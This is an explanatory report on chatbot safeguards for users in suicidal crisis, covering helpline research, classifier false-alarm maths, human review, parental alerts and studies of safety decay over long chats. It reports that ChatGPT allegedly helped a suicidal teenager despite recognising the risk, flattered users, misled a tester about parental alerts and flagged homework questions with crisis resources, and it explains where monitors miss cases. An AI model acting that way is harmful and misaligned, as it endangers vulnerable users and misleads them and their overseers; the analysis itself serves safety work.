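Referring people to a helpline doesn't help those who don't call. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, including those whose chatbot had repeatedly recommended it. One participant was frustrated that "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep.

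The same survey's findings on other kinds of help are fairly encouraging. After the conversation, 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to a friend or relative. But the researchers recruited through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and 79% of the respondents were satisfied with the conversation they described. Only four had been actively suicidal at the time, so the results apply more to distressed people than to people close to an attempt.

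Larger studies of other online services found that some people do follow a referral. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied 1,580 users of Koko, a peer-support app, whose posts had suggested a crisis. All saw a list of crisis services, and the app asked roughly half of them how likely they were to use it. Only 22% of that half said "very likely". The others could then read short answers to common worries. For instance, people who feared that a call would bring the police learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

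Several hours later, 49% of this group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 40% of those who saw only the list. However, only 41% of users answered the follow-up question. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as not having used a service, the figures drop to 21% and 16%. The most common reason for reluctance was "I just want to chat", which helps explain why chatbots appeal to the same people.

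A later trial with Koko found a much larger difference. *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) compared social media users who were given a crisis number with others who were given a one-minute exercise. In the exercise group, 78% said they had used their resources, against 39% of the others. The exercise group's hopelessness had also fallen further ten minutes later. The two groups may not have received the same resources, so the 78% can't be taken as the share who called a crisis line.

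A Dutch trial was less successful. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of the Netherlands' suicide prevention helpline. Around 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) reports a trial with 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and little wish to contact the helpline. Researchers asked them all what was putting them off. Half then read a message written for their reason, and half read the standard advice. Of those who finished, 33% of the people given the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 36% of those given the standard advice.

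The tailored message did no better, though people who read it said they were more likely to make contact later. About a third of the people who finished the trial clicked the link, which may be the more interesting result because the trial had excluded anyone already keen to call. The comparison with the usual 10% is only rough, since participants had volunteered for a study and more than a third dropped out. Still, asking people what is stopping them and then showing them a direct link may matter more than the wording of the message between them.

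Search engines have shown helpline notices for years. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, found no sign that the notices did harm and no detectable change in people's later searches. They couldn't see whether anyone had called a helpline. A crisis number is worth including because it is easy to include and some people use it, but a chatbot that offers nothing else will fail most of the people it is meant to help.

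### What clinicians do instead of giving a number

A clinician who learns that someone may be suicidal asks about it directly. Judd and colleagues cite research suggesting that asking may even reduce suicidal thoughts. They also cite a review of nearly 50 years of trials, in which treatments that addressed suicide explicitly worked better than those that avoided it.

The clinician then tries to limit access to means by putting time and distance between the person and anything they have thought of using, usually with someone else's help. Intense suicidal crises often pass, so a delay can save a life, and the reviews that Cheng and Yom-Tov cite treat restricting access as crucial to prevention. The clinician also looks for a particular person who can help, because "your sister, tonight" is easier to act on than "someone you trust". Finally, the clinician stays until the person makes contact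 with help, which might mean ringing the crisis line together or waiting for the sister to arrive.

Much of this goes into a safety plan of the kind NICE recommends. In 2018, Barbara Stanley and colleagues published a study of 1,640 American veterans who had come to emergency departments with suicidal concerns. Some wrote a safety plan with staff and received follow-up phone calls, while others had the usual care. Over the next six months, about 3% of the first group showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5% of the second. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the phone calls may account for part of the difference.

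Planning may also work in writing. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) describes strong evidence that a similar one-session method, crisis response planning, reduces suicidal thoughts and behaviour in adults. In *Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning for Youth*, Gorka, Fuller and colleagues tried a chat-based version with young people at high risk, mainly to find out whether the format was workable. The trial doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot could do the same job unsupervised.

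A chatbot can carry out part of each step:

| Step | What a chatbot can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Ask about suicidal thoughts, plans and intent | See or hear the person, or check the answers |
| Limit access to means | Suggest that someone else helps make the home safer, without discussing methods | Remove anything, or confirm that somebody has |
| Involve a named person | Help choose someone and draft a message | Contact that person, unless the product has a feature for it |
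| Stay until contact is made | Keep replying, and ask whether the person has answered | Check on a user who has stopped typing |

Suppose a user has already said that they don't want to ring a crisis line. Repeating the number is unlikely to change their mind. A reply closer to clinical practice might be:

> Okay, you don't have to ring a stranger right now. I do want to ask you plainly: are you thinking about killing yourself tonight? You said earlier that your sister is usually up late. We could write to her together, even something as short as "I'm having a really bad night, can you call me?"

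*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* calls this a bridge conversation, because it prepares the user to talk to another person. The paper warns that such a conversation may not be suitable when someone needs immediate help. If this user answered that they were about to act, the chatbot should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line at once and to get near another person, whatever they had said about strangers.

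Bridge conversations are a proposal based on survey answers and interviews with 16 mental health experts. Nobody has yet shown that these conversations lead more people to human help than a hotline message does. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and outside groups, lists the handoff to real-world care among the field's key challenges, especially when users don't want it.

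The advice to stay until contact is made also includes a stopping point, which an ordinary chatbot lacks. A clinician sits with someone until a relative arrives, then hands over and leaves. A chatbot can be just as supportive and still be the only one the user talks to a month later. If a user returns night after night without telling anyone else, the chatbot should try harder to help them reach a person.

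### Ending the conversation automatically

Adam Raine's parents want a much firmer rule. Among other things, they ask the court to require OpenAI to end conversations automatically when users discuss self-harm or suicide methods and to build in refusals that nobody can get around.

The best argument for an automatic cut-off is reliability. The plaintiffs count roughly 50 self-harm chats a day in April 2025. Even if ChatGPT had handled 99% of them well, Adam would have received a bad reply about every two days. A cut-off doesn't depend on the model's judgement in each chat, and a closed conversation can't drift into helping with self-harm. A cut-off would also stop the chatbot competing with the people around the user, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Adam's brother. Adam's parents can reasonably say that having no conversation would have been better than having that one.

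One clinical objection to ending the conversation is that someone who has finally mentioned suicide would see it close because they mentioned it. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, a third of respondents had chosen a chatbot because they feared people would judge them. Being cut off could confirm that fear. It would teach users which words to leave out next time, so the chatbot would have less warning. It would also interrupt any safety plan in progress, and the user could open a less careful chatbot.

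The trigger is also a problem. Read broadly, it would end conversations with a bereaved parent, a teenager worried about a friend, and someone describing self-injury that stopped ten years ago. Even a useful conversation about making a home safer has to mention means of self-harm. A narrower trigger would catch fewer of these people but would require judgements that the plaintiffs don't trust the software to make.

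Neither side has direct evidence, because nobody has compared how suicidal users fare when a chatbot ends the conversation and when it continues. The clinical case for continuing is based on experience with human helpers, and a chatbot's departure may hurt less than a therapist's. The parents' case for ending the conversation is based largely on one that went terribly wrong, which doesn't show how many other people would be left alone at a bad moment.

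The lawsuit's demand for firm refusals can be separated from its demand for a cut-off, though, and is much easier to accept. A chatbot can refuse every request about methods, however the user phrases it, and still ask about the user and help them reach someone. A cut-off would also be less worrying if it came only after a counsellor had joined the chat, but that requires enough counsellors. It is better for a chatbot working alone to refuse the information and keep talking, as long as it keeps refusing. If it starts giving the information after hundreds of messages, the parents' argument for ending the conversation becomes hard to answer.

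## How are safeguards supposed to hold over a long conversation?

A chatbot that refuses to give information about suicide but continues the conversation must keep refusing for as long as the user keeps asking. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company, describes a "stack of layered safeguards" in ChatGPT and concedes that one of them, the model's safety training, can degrade in long exchanges.

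An extra guardrail helps only if it catches messages that the others miss. Two guardrails that each miss one dangerous message in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in ten if they miss the same messages.

### One message, several guardrails

A woman might spend two hours telling ChatGPT about the collapse of her café, saying that she can't face her staff and has stopped sleeping, and then write, "It won't matter by Friday anyway." Several guardrails might respond, and they don't all receive the same information.

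| Guardrail | What triggers it | What it sees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reply | Every message | The current chat, saved memories and any safety summary | Misses the hint, or catches it and replies badly |
| Blocking classifier | A reply that appears to break the safety rules | At least the reply; OpenAI hasn't said how much else | Scores the danger too low |
| Routing to a safer model | Signs of distress | Apparently message by message | Switches too late, or to a model that carries on as before |
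| Crisis-line prompt | Signs of suicidal intent | The current chat | Appears too rarely, or so often that people ignore it |
| Break reminder | A very long session | Apparently the length of one chat | Takes no account of time spent in other chats |
| Human review | An automated flag | The flagged situation; OpenAI hasn't said how much of the chat | Too many flags for the reviewers |
| Alert to a parent or contact | A reviewer's decision | The recipient gets a brief notice, without the chat | Nobody is linked, or the notice comes late |

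The model writing the reply is well placed to understand the message because it can connect Friday with the staff and the lost sleep. But it has only what she has told it, so it helps if the model asks questions. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* compared replies to the same mental health prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen version in August 2026. Before the launch, nearly every reply to a prompt that warranted crisis help contained a question, usually a safety check. Afterwards, 13% did. When the model asks fewer questions, any classifier has fewer answers to score, so a weakness in the first layer also weakens the others.

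If the model replies badly, a classifier may block the reply before she reads it. OpenAI said in August 2025 that this protection was stronger for minors and for people who weren't logged in. It also said the classifier had missed some replies it should have blocked, usually because it rated the content as less serious than it was. A classifier that looks for forbidden content would also pass "Friday will be here before you know it!", which is harmless in almost any other conversation.

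In autumn 2025 OpenAI began routing sensitive conversations from some models to others that it considered safer. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said the switch was temporary and happened message by message. If the router relied mostly on the café owner's last message, it would probably keep her on the same model.

Even after a timely switch, the new model has to continue a conversation that another model has shaped. Anthropic has tested a similar situation, using conversations about suicide, self-harm and other struggles that users had shared as feedback, in which older Claude models had sometimes responded poorly. Newer models had to continue from the middle, reading the earlier replies as their own, which makes it harder to change direction. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73%, and the older Opus 4.1 36%. So routing can improve the replies partway through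 a conversation, but a lot depends on which model takes over.

Anthropic's results for sycophancy were much worse. In a similar test, Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Anthropic had trained to push back more, did so 37% of the time. Anthropic had not picked these conversations for their bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. Still, the company saw significant room for improvement, and a user who has spent weeks building a theory with a flattering model might get little help from switching models.

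### Helplines and reminders

ChatGPT can mention a helpline in its reply, and the app can show a "Help is available" message with a crisis number. OpenAI gets its local helplines from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of crisis services around the world and also supplies Anthropic.

Common Sense Media asked three child and adolescent psychiatrists to decide in advance which of its 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource, and they chose 201. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, replies to those prompts named a hotline 33% of the time before the teen launch and 23% after it. The rate fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for depression. Encouragement to tell a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, which many clinicians would welcome. The two rounds of tests took place weeks apart, so either the teen settings or a change in the underlying model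 could explain the differences.

ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which warranted them. A teenager who has often been given these resources when asking about homework troubles may ignore them in a crisis.

Once Claude's crisis banner has appeared, it doesn't reappear for about two hours, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. This avoids constant interruptions, but if the conversation gets worse during that time, any further mention of a helpline has to come from Claude itself. The banner now also links to a free, anonymous safety-plan tool from Koko, the peer-support organization whose trials are described above. The tool takes about five minutes to use, and neither Koko nor the helplines receive anything from the user's chats.

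Break reminders are the crudest of these measures. Common Sense Media's testers sent nearly 2,000 prompts to the teen version of ChatGPT and saw two reminders, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions in which they spread close to 400 prompts over several chats. A reminder based on the length of one chat will miss a teenager who spends the whole evening on ChatGPT but opens a new chat for every subject.

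Ordinary product features can also interfere with safeguards. During a test conversation about four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT asked the tester which of two replies they preferred. An hour into another conversation, about disordered eating, it asked the tester to rate it in the App Store. Anything the classifiers had detected evidently hadn't reached the parts of the app that ask for feedback.

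### Why only one flag in eight is correct

False alarms are unavoidable because of the disease-screening problem described earlier. They do much more harm when the system alerts a user's mother than when it shows a banner, which the user can dismiss with a click.

Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it doesn't flag. OpenAI hasn't published either figure for its self-harm classifiers, but 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be very good. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At those rates, a classifier would flag about 142 of the 150 and miss 8. It would also flag 1% of the other 99,850 people, or about 999. About one in eight of the 1,141 flags would be correct.

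Accuracy figures hide this problem. The Raine complaint cites OpenAI documentation that puts its moderation tool's accuracy at detecting self-harm content at up to 99.8%. But OpenAI estimates that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent, so a program that never flagged anything would be correct for 99.95% of messages.

A classifier that scores every message separately is more likely to raise a false alarm in a long conversation. With 99% specificity per message, a well person who sends 100 messages in a week has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent.

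A company can raise the score needed to trigger a flag. The second and third rows below use invented figures to show the effect on the same group of 100,000 people.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 99% | 142 | 999 | 8 |
| Medium | 70% | 99.9% | 105 | 100 | 45 |
| High | 40% | 99.99% | 60 | 10 | 90 |

With the high threshold, six flags in seven are correct, but the classifier misses most of the people it should find. No single threshold suits every purpose, so a company can use a low one for showing a helpline and a high one for contacting a relative. The companies' statements suggest that they do something like this. Anthropic says it would rather show its banner when nobody needs it than miss someone who does. It also shows the banner to people worried about somebody else, and to people reading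 or writing fiction with suicide as a major theme.

Waiting for more evidence is another way to cut false alarms. In the example, one flag means a 12.5% chance that the person is at risk, and a second, independent flag would raise that to about 93%. In practice the flags aren't independent, because a crime novelist will set off the same classifier every day, but several different signals over several days are still much better evidence than one. However, a person who says plainly, but only once, that they are in crisis may get no response from a system that requires a pattern.

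### What human reviewers add

Human reviewers can distinguish someone writing a novel from someone in danger, but only by reading private conversations. With 900 million weekly users, the classifier would produce about 10.3 million flags a week at the low threshold, roughly 9 million of them false. If each flag took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need more than 21,000 full-time reviewers. They would read private messages from millions of users who were in no danger, including messages about a divorce or a novel.

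OpenAI has so far limited who gets this kind of review. In August 2025 it described human review only for users who seemed to be planning to harm others, with referral to the police if the threat was imminent. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". That September, OpenAI extended review to self-harm for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. It accepted that some alerts would be false alarms but said this was better than staying silent. It was also working out when to call emergency services if a life was in danger and no parent could be reached.

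The trusted-contact feature for adults followed in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the person a user names has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the team is worried, the contact gets a short notice that self-harm came up, with encouragement to check in. The notice does not include the chat.

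Warning the user first is honest, and it may lead them to contact the person themselves, as a good bridge conversation would, but it may also make them stop typing. The greater weakness is that nobody gets a notice unless the user has named someone in advance, and people with nobody to name may be the ones who most need the feature.

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists three grounds for an alert about a teenager: a serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating that could endanger health, and the deactivation of an account over conversations about violence. OpenAI warns that alerts are not real-time monitoring. The parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent finds out if the teenager does it.

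The alerts have arrived at different speeds. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that they took at least 24 hours in a November 2025 test. In 2026, Common Sense Media ran longer tests, lasting weeks, and received four alerts. Before the teen launch, one came three hours after the first crisis-level message and another came three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour of testing on those subjects. Conversations that continued on the same subjects after the launch produced no further alerts, and neither post-launch alert gave the time of the chat that triggered it.

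Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the later result sound worse than it was. The psychiatrists had judged that only 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource, and nobody would want a separate alert for each one. More worrying, only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced any alerts. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. Four alerts are too few to be sure, and the linking delay may be part of the explanation, but a system built to wait for several signals would behave this way.

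ChatGPT's replies can also contradict the alert system. On one linked account with parental notifications switched on, it told a tester that it wouldn't contact their parents. That was true only in that a separate system would contact them. A teenager who believed the reply would have good reason to feel tricked when an alert arrived.

Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told Engadget that he wanted to know how many chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, how many reviewers it has, and how long they spend on each chat. Without those numbers, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which row of the table the company has chosen.

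### Safety summaries

The café owner might close the chat after her remark about Friday, open a new one the next morning, and ask an ordinary shopping question that would worry anyone who had read the previous night's conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was still researching how to carry warning signs from one chat to the next. It announced the safety summary for this purpose in May 2026.

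A safety summary is a short factual note about something in an earlier conversation that may matter for safety. A separate model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes these summaries in rare, high-risk situations involving possible suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI hasn't published the exact trigger. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped the company decide when to create a summary and how much of the earlier conversation to consider.

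OpenAI has published no real example, but the café owner's summary might record that on Wednesday night she described a business failure and lack of sleep, and implied that she would not be alive after Friday. It would not record her favourite recipes, because these summaries are separate from the memory feature that ChatGPT uses to personalize its replies.

OpenAI keeps a summary "only for a limited time". It hasn't said whether this means days or months, although it consulted its experts about how long to keep them. If a person's crisis returns every few weeks, a summary deleted too soon would be gone when it was needed, but keeping summaries too long would leave people under suspicion for one bad night. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether users can see summaries about themselves or have them corrected.

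ChatGPT is supposed to use the note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. The model would then receive Wednesday's warning along with the café owner's shopping question, and could ask how she is, decline the risky part of the request, or direct her to help. If she asked for a soup recipe instead, the note should make no difference. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without such notes.

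The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. Accuracy matters more in a summary than in a single reply because a mistake in a summary can affect several later chats, and the user may not know why ChatGPT has become so cautious.

The list of subjects does not include delusions. A user who believed his printer was spying on him would presumably get a summary only once he seemed likely to hurt himself or somebody else, and by then he could have held the belief for months.

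### What the gains in 2026 amount to

The May 2026 announcement covered both the summaries and new training for recognizing risk within a single chat. OpenAI reported these gains in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI didn't publish the rates before and after, or say whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. If the rate started at 40%, a relative gain of 50% would raise it to 60%, while a gain of 50 percentage points would raise it to 90%.

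Since no rate can exceed 100%, the old safe-response rate was at most 67% if the 50% is a relative increase, or at most 50% if it means percentage points. So before the update, ChatGPT gave the wrong kind of reply in at least a third of these long self-harm conversations. By the same reasoning, it failed at least 28% of the self-harm tests across conversations. (These limits would not hold if OpenAI meant that failures fell by 50%, but it wrote that safe-response performance improved.) These were deliberately hard cases, and ordinary users would have seen a much lower failure rate.

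### The October 2025 figures

OpenAI's earlier test results are easier to interpret because they include rates as well as gains. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version. In tests of emotional reliance on the chatbot, compliance rose from 50% to 97%.

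An automated system graded those tests. Clinicians also found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on hard self-harm conversations, in a sample of 630. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standard on self-harm had become 65% rarer in real use, but it gave no starting rate, so the number that remained is unknown.

OpenAI tested long conversations separately, using realistic scenarios that were likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. It didn't say whether it was counting replies or whole conversations. If 95% is the rate for each reply, and errors are independent, a user who made twenty risky requests would have a 64% chance of getting at least one bad answer. If it is the rate for whole conversations, the models are far more reliable than that. The chart OpenAI published with the estimate covers users who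 ask for instructions, which a model can handle by refusing. It doesn't cover someone like the café owner, who has asked for nothing.

In Anthropic's published results, its three 4.5 models responded appropriately to single messages with a clear risk between 98.6% and 99.3% of the time. In longer test conversations, the rate was 86% for Opus 4.5 and 78% for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. The longer tests also used more criteria, such as whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, so length alone doesn't explain the lower scores.

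Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt that Claude.ai users get, which can affect how safely a model responds. When Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came out in 2026, Anthropic found that their replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and largely addressed this by changing the Claude.ai system prompt. Anthropic again found that the prompt's safety instructions improved the handling of harmful requests in the successor model, Mythos 5.1. Safeguards are meant to work in layers like this, but a business that builds its own app on one of these models has to write its own prompt, and may not know which weaknesses Anthropic's prompt was correcting.

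### 377 flagged messages

The best-documented example of classifiers at work over a long series of conversations comes from a lawsuit. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework. That autumn he told it that he felt numb and anxious, and then he began talking about suicide. By March 2025, according to the complaint by Edelson PC, he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day, often until after two in the morning. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline".

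The complaint alleges that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times before his death on 11 April, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's moderation system allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. OpenAI denies liability, and no court has ruled on these figures.

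It isn't entirely clear where the scores came from. His parents' lawyers say that OpenAI's systems recorded them in real time, but they also cite OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can run on any text. Some of the scores may therefore come from a later analysis. The lawyers' counts are also hard to reconcile. The April figures given earlier work out at around 50 exchanges a day with self-harm language, far more than the 20 or so messages flagged each week. Either the classifier missed most of these exchanges, or the larger count includes ChatGPT's own words and much milder remarks.

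Despite these doubts, detection seems to have been good enough to justify a response. A novelist might send one message that scores above 90%, but this 16-year-old sent 23, along with photographs of injuries that the image system allegedly recognized as signs of self-harm. These are hard to explain as false positives, and a reviewer who looked at the account for five minutes would surely have been alarmed.

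But by OpenAI's own description, no human reviewer would have looked at the conversations. The human review it described that August was for threats to other people, and parental alerts did not exist until late September, more than five months after Adam died. The score could therefore have been 100% every time without bringing in another person. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of the conversations.

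Adam's parents argue that OpenAI could have acted, since ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and blocks some images. These refusals show that OpenAI could block a single dangerous reply, though they don't end the chat. OpenAI says it already had classifiers for that purpose.

In the last exchange, hours before he died, Adam uploaded a photograph of the preparations he had made, and the moderation tool allegedly scored it at 0% for self-harm. A classifier that judges one image by itself can easily miss what the image means, especially if it shows nobody hurt. The model, which had the rest of the conversation, allegedly told Adam, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it", mentioned the date he had set for his death, and answered his question anyway. If that is accurate, the model recognized the risk that the classifier had missed, but its training failed to stop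 it from helping.

The same conversations would be subject to more guardrails today. A safety summary could carry a warning from one chat to the next, and months of flagged messages are the kind of history that produced alerts in Common Sense Media's tests. His parents would still have had to link their account to his, and ChatGPT would have had to treat him as a teenager. That is simple if a user gives his real age when signing up. Common Sense Media's testers also used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote about middle school and being 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age but never moved them to the teen version over seven days and about 1,000 prompts.

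## Do guardrails weaken as a conversation grows longer?

OpenAI wrote on 26 August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later it gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

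OpenAI can see conversations that outsiders can't, and it had little to gain from inventing this weakness on the day a family sued the company over it. The word "degrade" slightly favors OpenAI because it implies that the training was sound to begin with. But OpenAI gave no figures for how many messages this takes or how often it happens. It also didn't say whether individual replies get worse or longer conversations simply contain more replies that could go wrong.

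### 100% and 73.5%

Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. Their complaint, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, says that GPT-4o had a "critical defect" that became apparent only after OpenAI published its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on safety tests released with the new model. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death*, the parents cite GPT-4o's self-harm scores of 100% in single-prompt tests and 73.5% in multi-turn dialogues.

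PPC Land mistakenly calls these success rates for "identifying" self-harm content. They measure how often an automated grader finds that a model's reply doesn't break OpenAI's rules, and a model could identify self-harm content correctly but still give a reply that breaks them.

The numbers themselves are right. They also appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published the same month for two models that anyone can download, along with scores for other models on the same tests:

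| Model | Standard test, self-harm | Multi-turn test, self-harm intent | Multi-turn test, self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 86.2% | 90.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.3% | 89.9% |

The second test was harder in other ways too. OpenAI created it because its recent models had nearly perfect scores on the old one, which was therefore no longer informative. The company describes the new conversations as longer and less straightforward, and says it expected lower scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds that these tests were built around cases in which the company's existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, so some of those cases may have come from it. If so, it would have scored poorly on them whatever their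 length.

The 26.5-point drop combines at least two changes, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate them. GPT-4o's scores also fell on subjects unrelated to suicide, including non-violent illegal activity, where its score went from 98.3% to 57.3%. A harder test would produce a drop across most subjects, but a model that weakens as conversations grow longer could too. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to make the same request at the first turn and at the fiftieth, and compare the replies.

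The table contains better evidence against GPT-4o than the comparison in the complaint. On multi-turn requests for instructions, GPT-4o broke the rules 26.5% of the time and o4-mini 9.9%. Both models were tested on the same conversations, so the difficulty of the test can't explain the gap. The gap suggests that a safer model was feasible, although OpenAI released o4-mini only a few days after Adam died. The GPT-4o scores may also not match the version he used, because OpenAI's system cards generally compare new models with the latest versions of older ones.

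OpenAI's later scores look encouraging but are hard to compare across documents. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version of ChatGPT's default model scores 80.5% on multi-turn self-harm instructions and the October version scores 89.0%. When OpenAI published results for GPT-5.1, it gave the same two versions 85.8% and 94.3%. The models were supposedly identical, so the test or the grading had presumably changed. Both scores rose by 5.3 points between the documents, which is more than half of the 8.5-point improvement OpenAI reported from August to October.

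### More chances to fail

A long conversation is more likely than a short one to include a failure, even if the model's guardrails never weaken. Suppose each reply independently has the same chance *p* of breaking the rules. The chance that all *n* replies are fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5%, the chance of at least one failure is about 5% after 10 replies and 63% after 200.

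Degradation means that *p* itself rises. The last column below shows a made-up example in which *p* starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.01 percentage points each turn.

| Turns | At least one failure, constant risk | At least one failure, rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 22% | 31% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 200 | 63% | 95% |

The two models predict almost the same risk after ten turns, so short tests do little to distinguish them. After 200 turns they differ enough to affect what a user or a company should do. If the risk per turn is constant, splitting a 200-turn chat into twenty chats of ten turns doesn't help, because the total risk is 63% either way. If the risk rises as a chat goes on, splitting it lowers the total from 95% to about 66%.

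Real failures aren't independent, because some users ask far riskier things than others and one bad reply can lead to another. Failures therefore cluster in fewer conversations than the formula predicts. The formula still helps interpret companies' test results. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking with simulated users who react to the model's replies over an extended conversation about self-harm or mental health. The score is the percentage of all the model's messages that comply with policy. If failures were independent, even a score of 99% would mean a violation in about 39% of conversations with 50 replies. An average over all messages also doesn't show whether violations come late in a conversation.

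These simulations are still better than fixed dialogues, in which the user's next message is the same whatever the model has just written. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than its predecessors in all the simulations. It used similar simulations for the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

### The same statement, early and late

Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, came closest to the comparison missing from OpenAI's system cards. They inserted 400 clinician-validated statements, some containing suicidal ideation, into eight transcripts, five from psychotherapy and three synthetic. The insertion points ranged from the beginning to 200 speaker turns in. A speaker turn is one person's contribution, so 200 of them make about 100 turns in the sense used here. Forty-nine models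 and eight clinicians then judged whether suicidal ideation was present.

The researchers preregistered the study by recording their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. They collected 1.4 million model answers. Clinicians had already decided which statements were suicidal, so no second AI had to judge the answers.

They scored everyone with F1, which combines the share of suicidal statements a reader catches with the share of the reader's flags that are correct. The formula is 2 × (catch rate × share correct) ÷ (catch rate + share correct). For example, a reader who catches 86% of the suicidal statements, and 86% of whose flags are correct, scores 0.86. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start of a transcript and 200 speaker turns in.

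Scores fell as conversations grew longer in every model family. Larger and newer models did better but still declined. At 200 speaker turns, eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians on this particular task. The clinicians' advantage was that their early performance was a good guide to their later performance.

Kalinich and colleagues then tested the 12 best models at up to 1,500 speaker turns, with different kinds of conversation before the statement. The conversation's content, rather than its length alone, explained the changes in score. Scores fell most after adversarial text. Repeating the instructions raised the median score by 0.12 in therapy transcripts and recovered a median of 89% of the loss. After adversarial text, it raised the median score by only 0.08 and recovered a median of 38%. Dividing each gain by the share of the loss recovered suggests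 losses of very roughly 0.13 in therapy transcripts and 0.21 after adversarial text.

This is the best evidence of a decline, because the statements stayed the same while their position changed. But it only covers detection, since the models labeled statements and did not have to answer a person who had made them. A model can detect a problem and still not respond to it, as happened when models that could spot a factual error failed to mention it during a routine task. The results apply most directly to a classifier that reads a whole conversation for warning signs, and they suggest that its developers should test it on long conversations.

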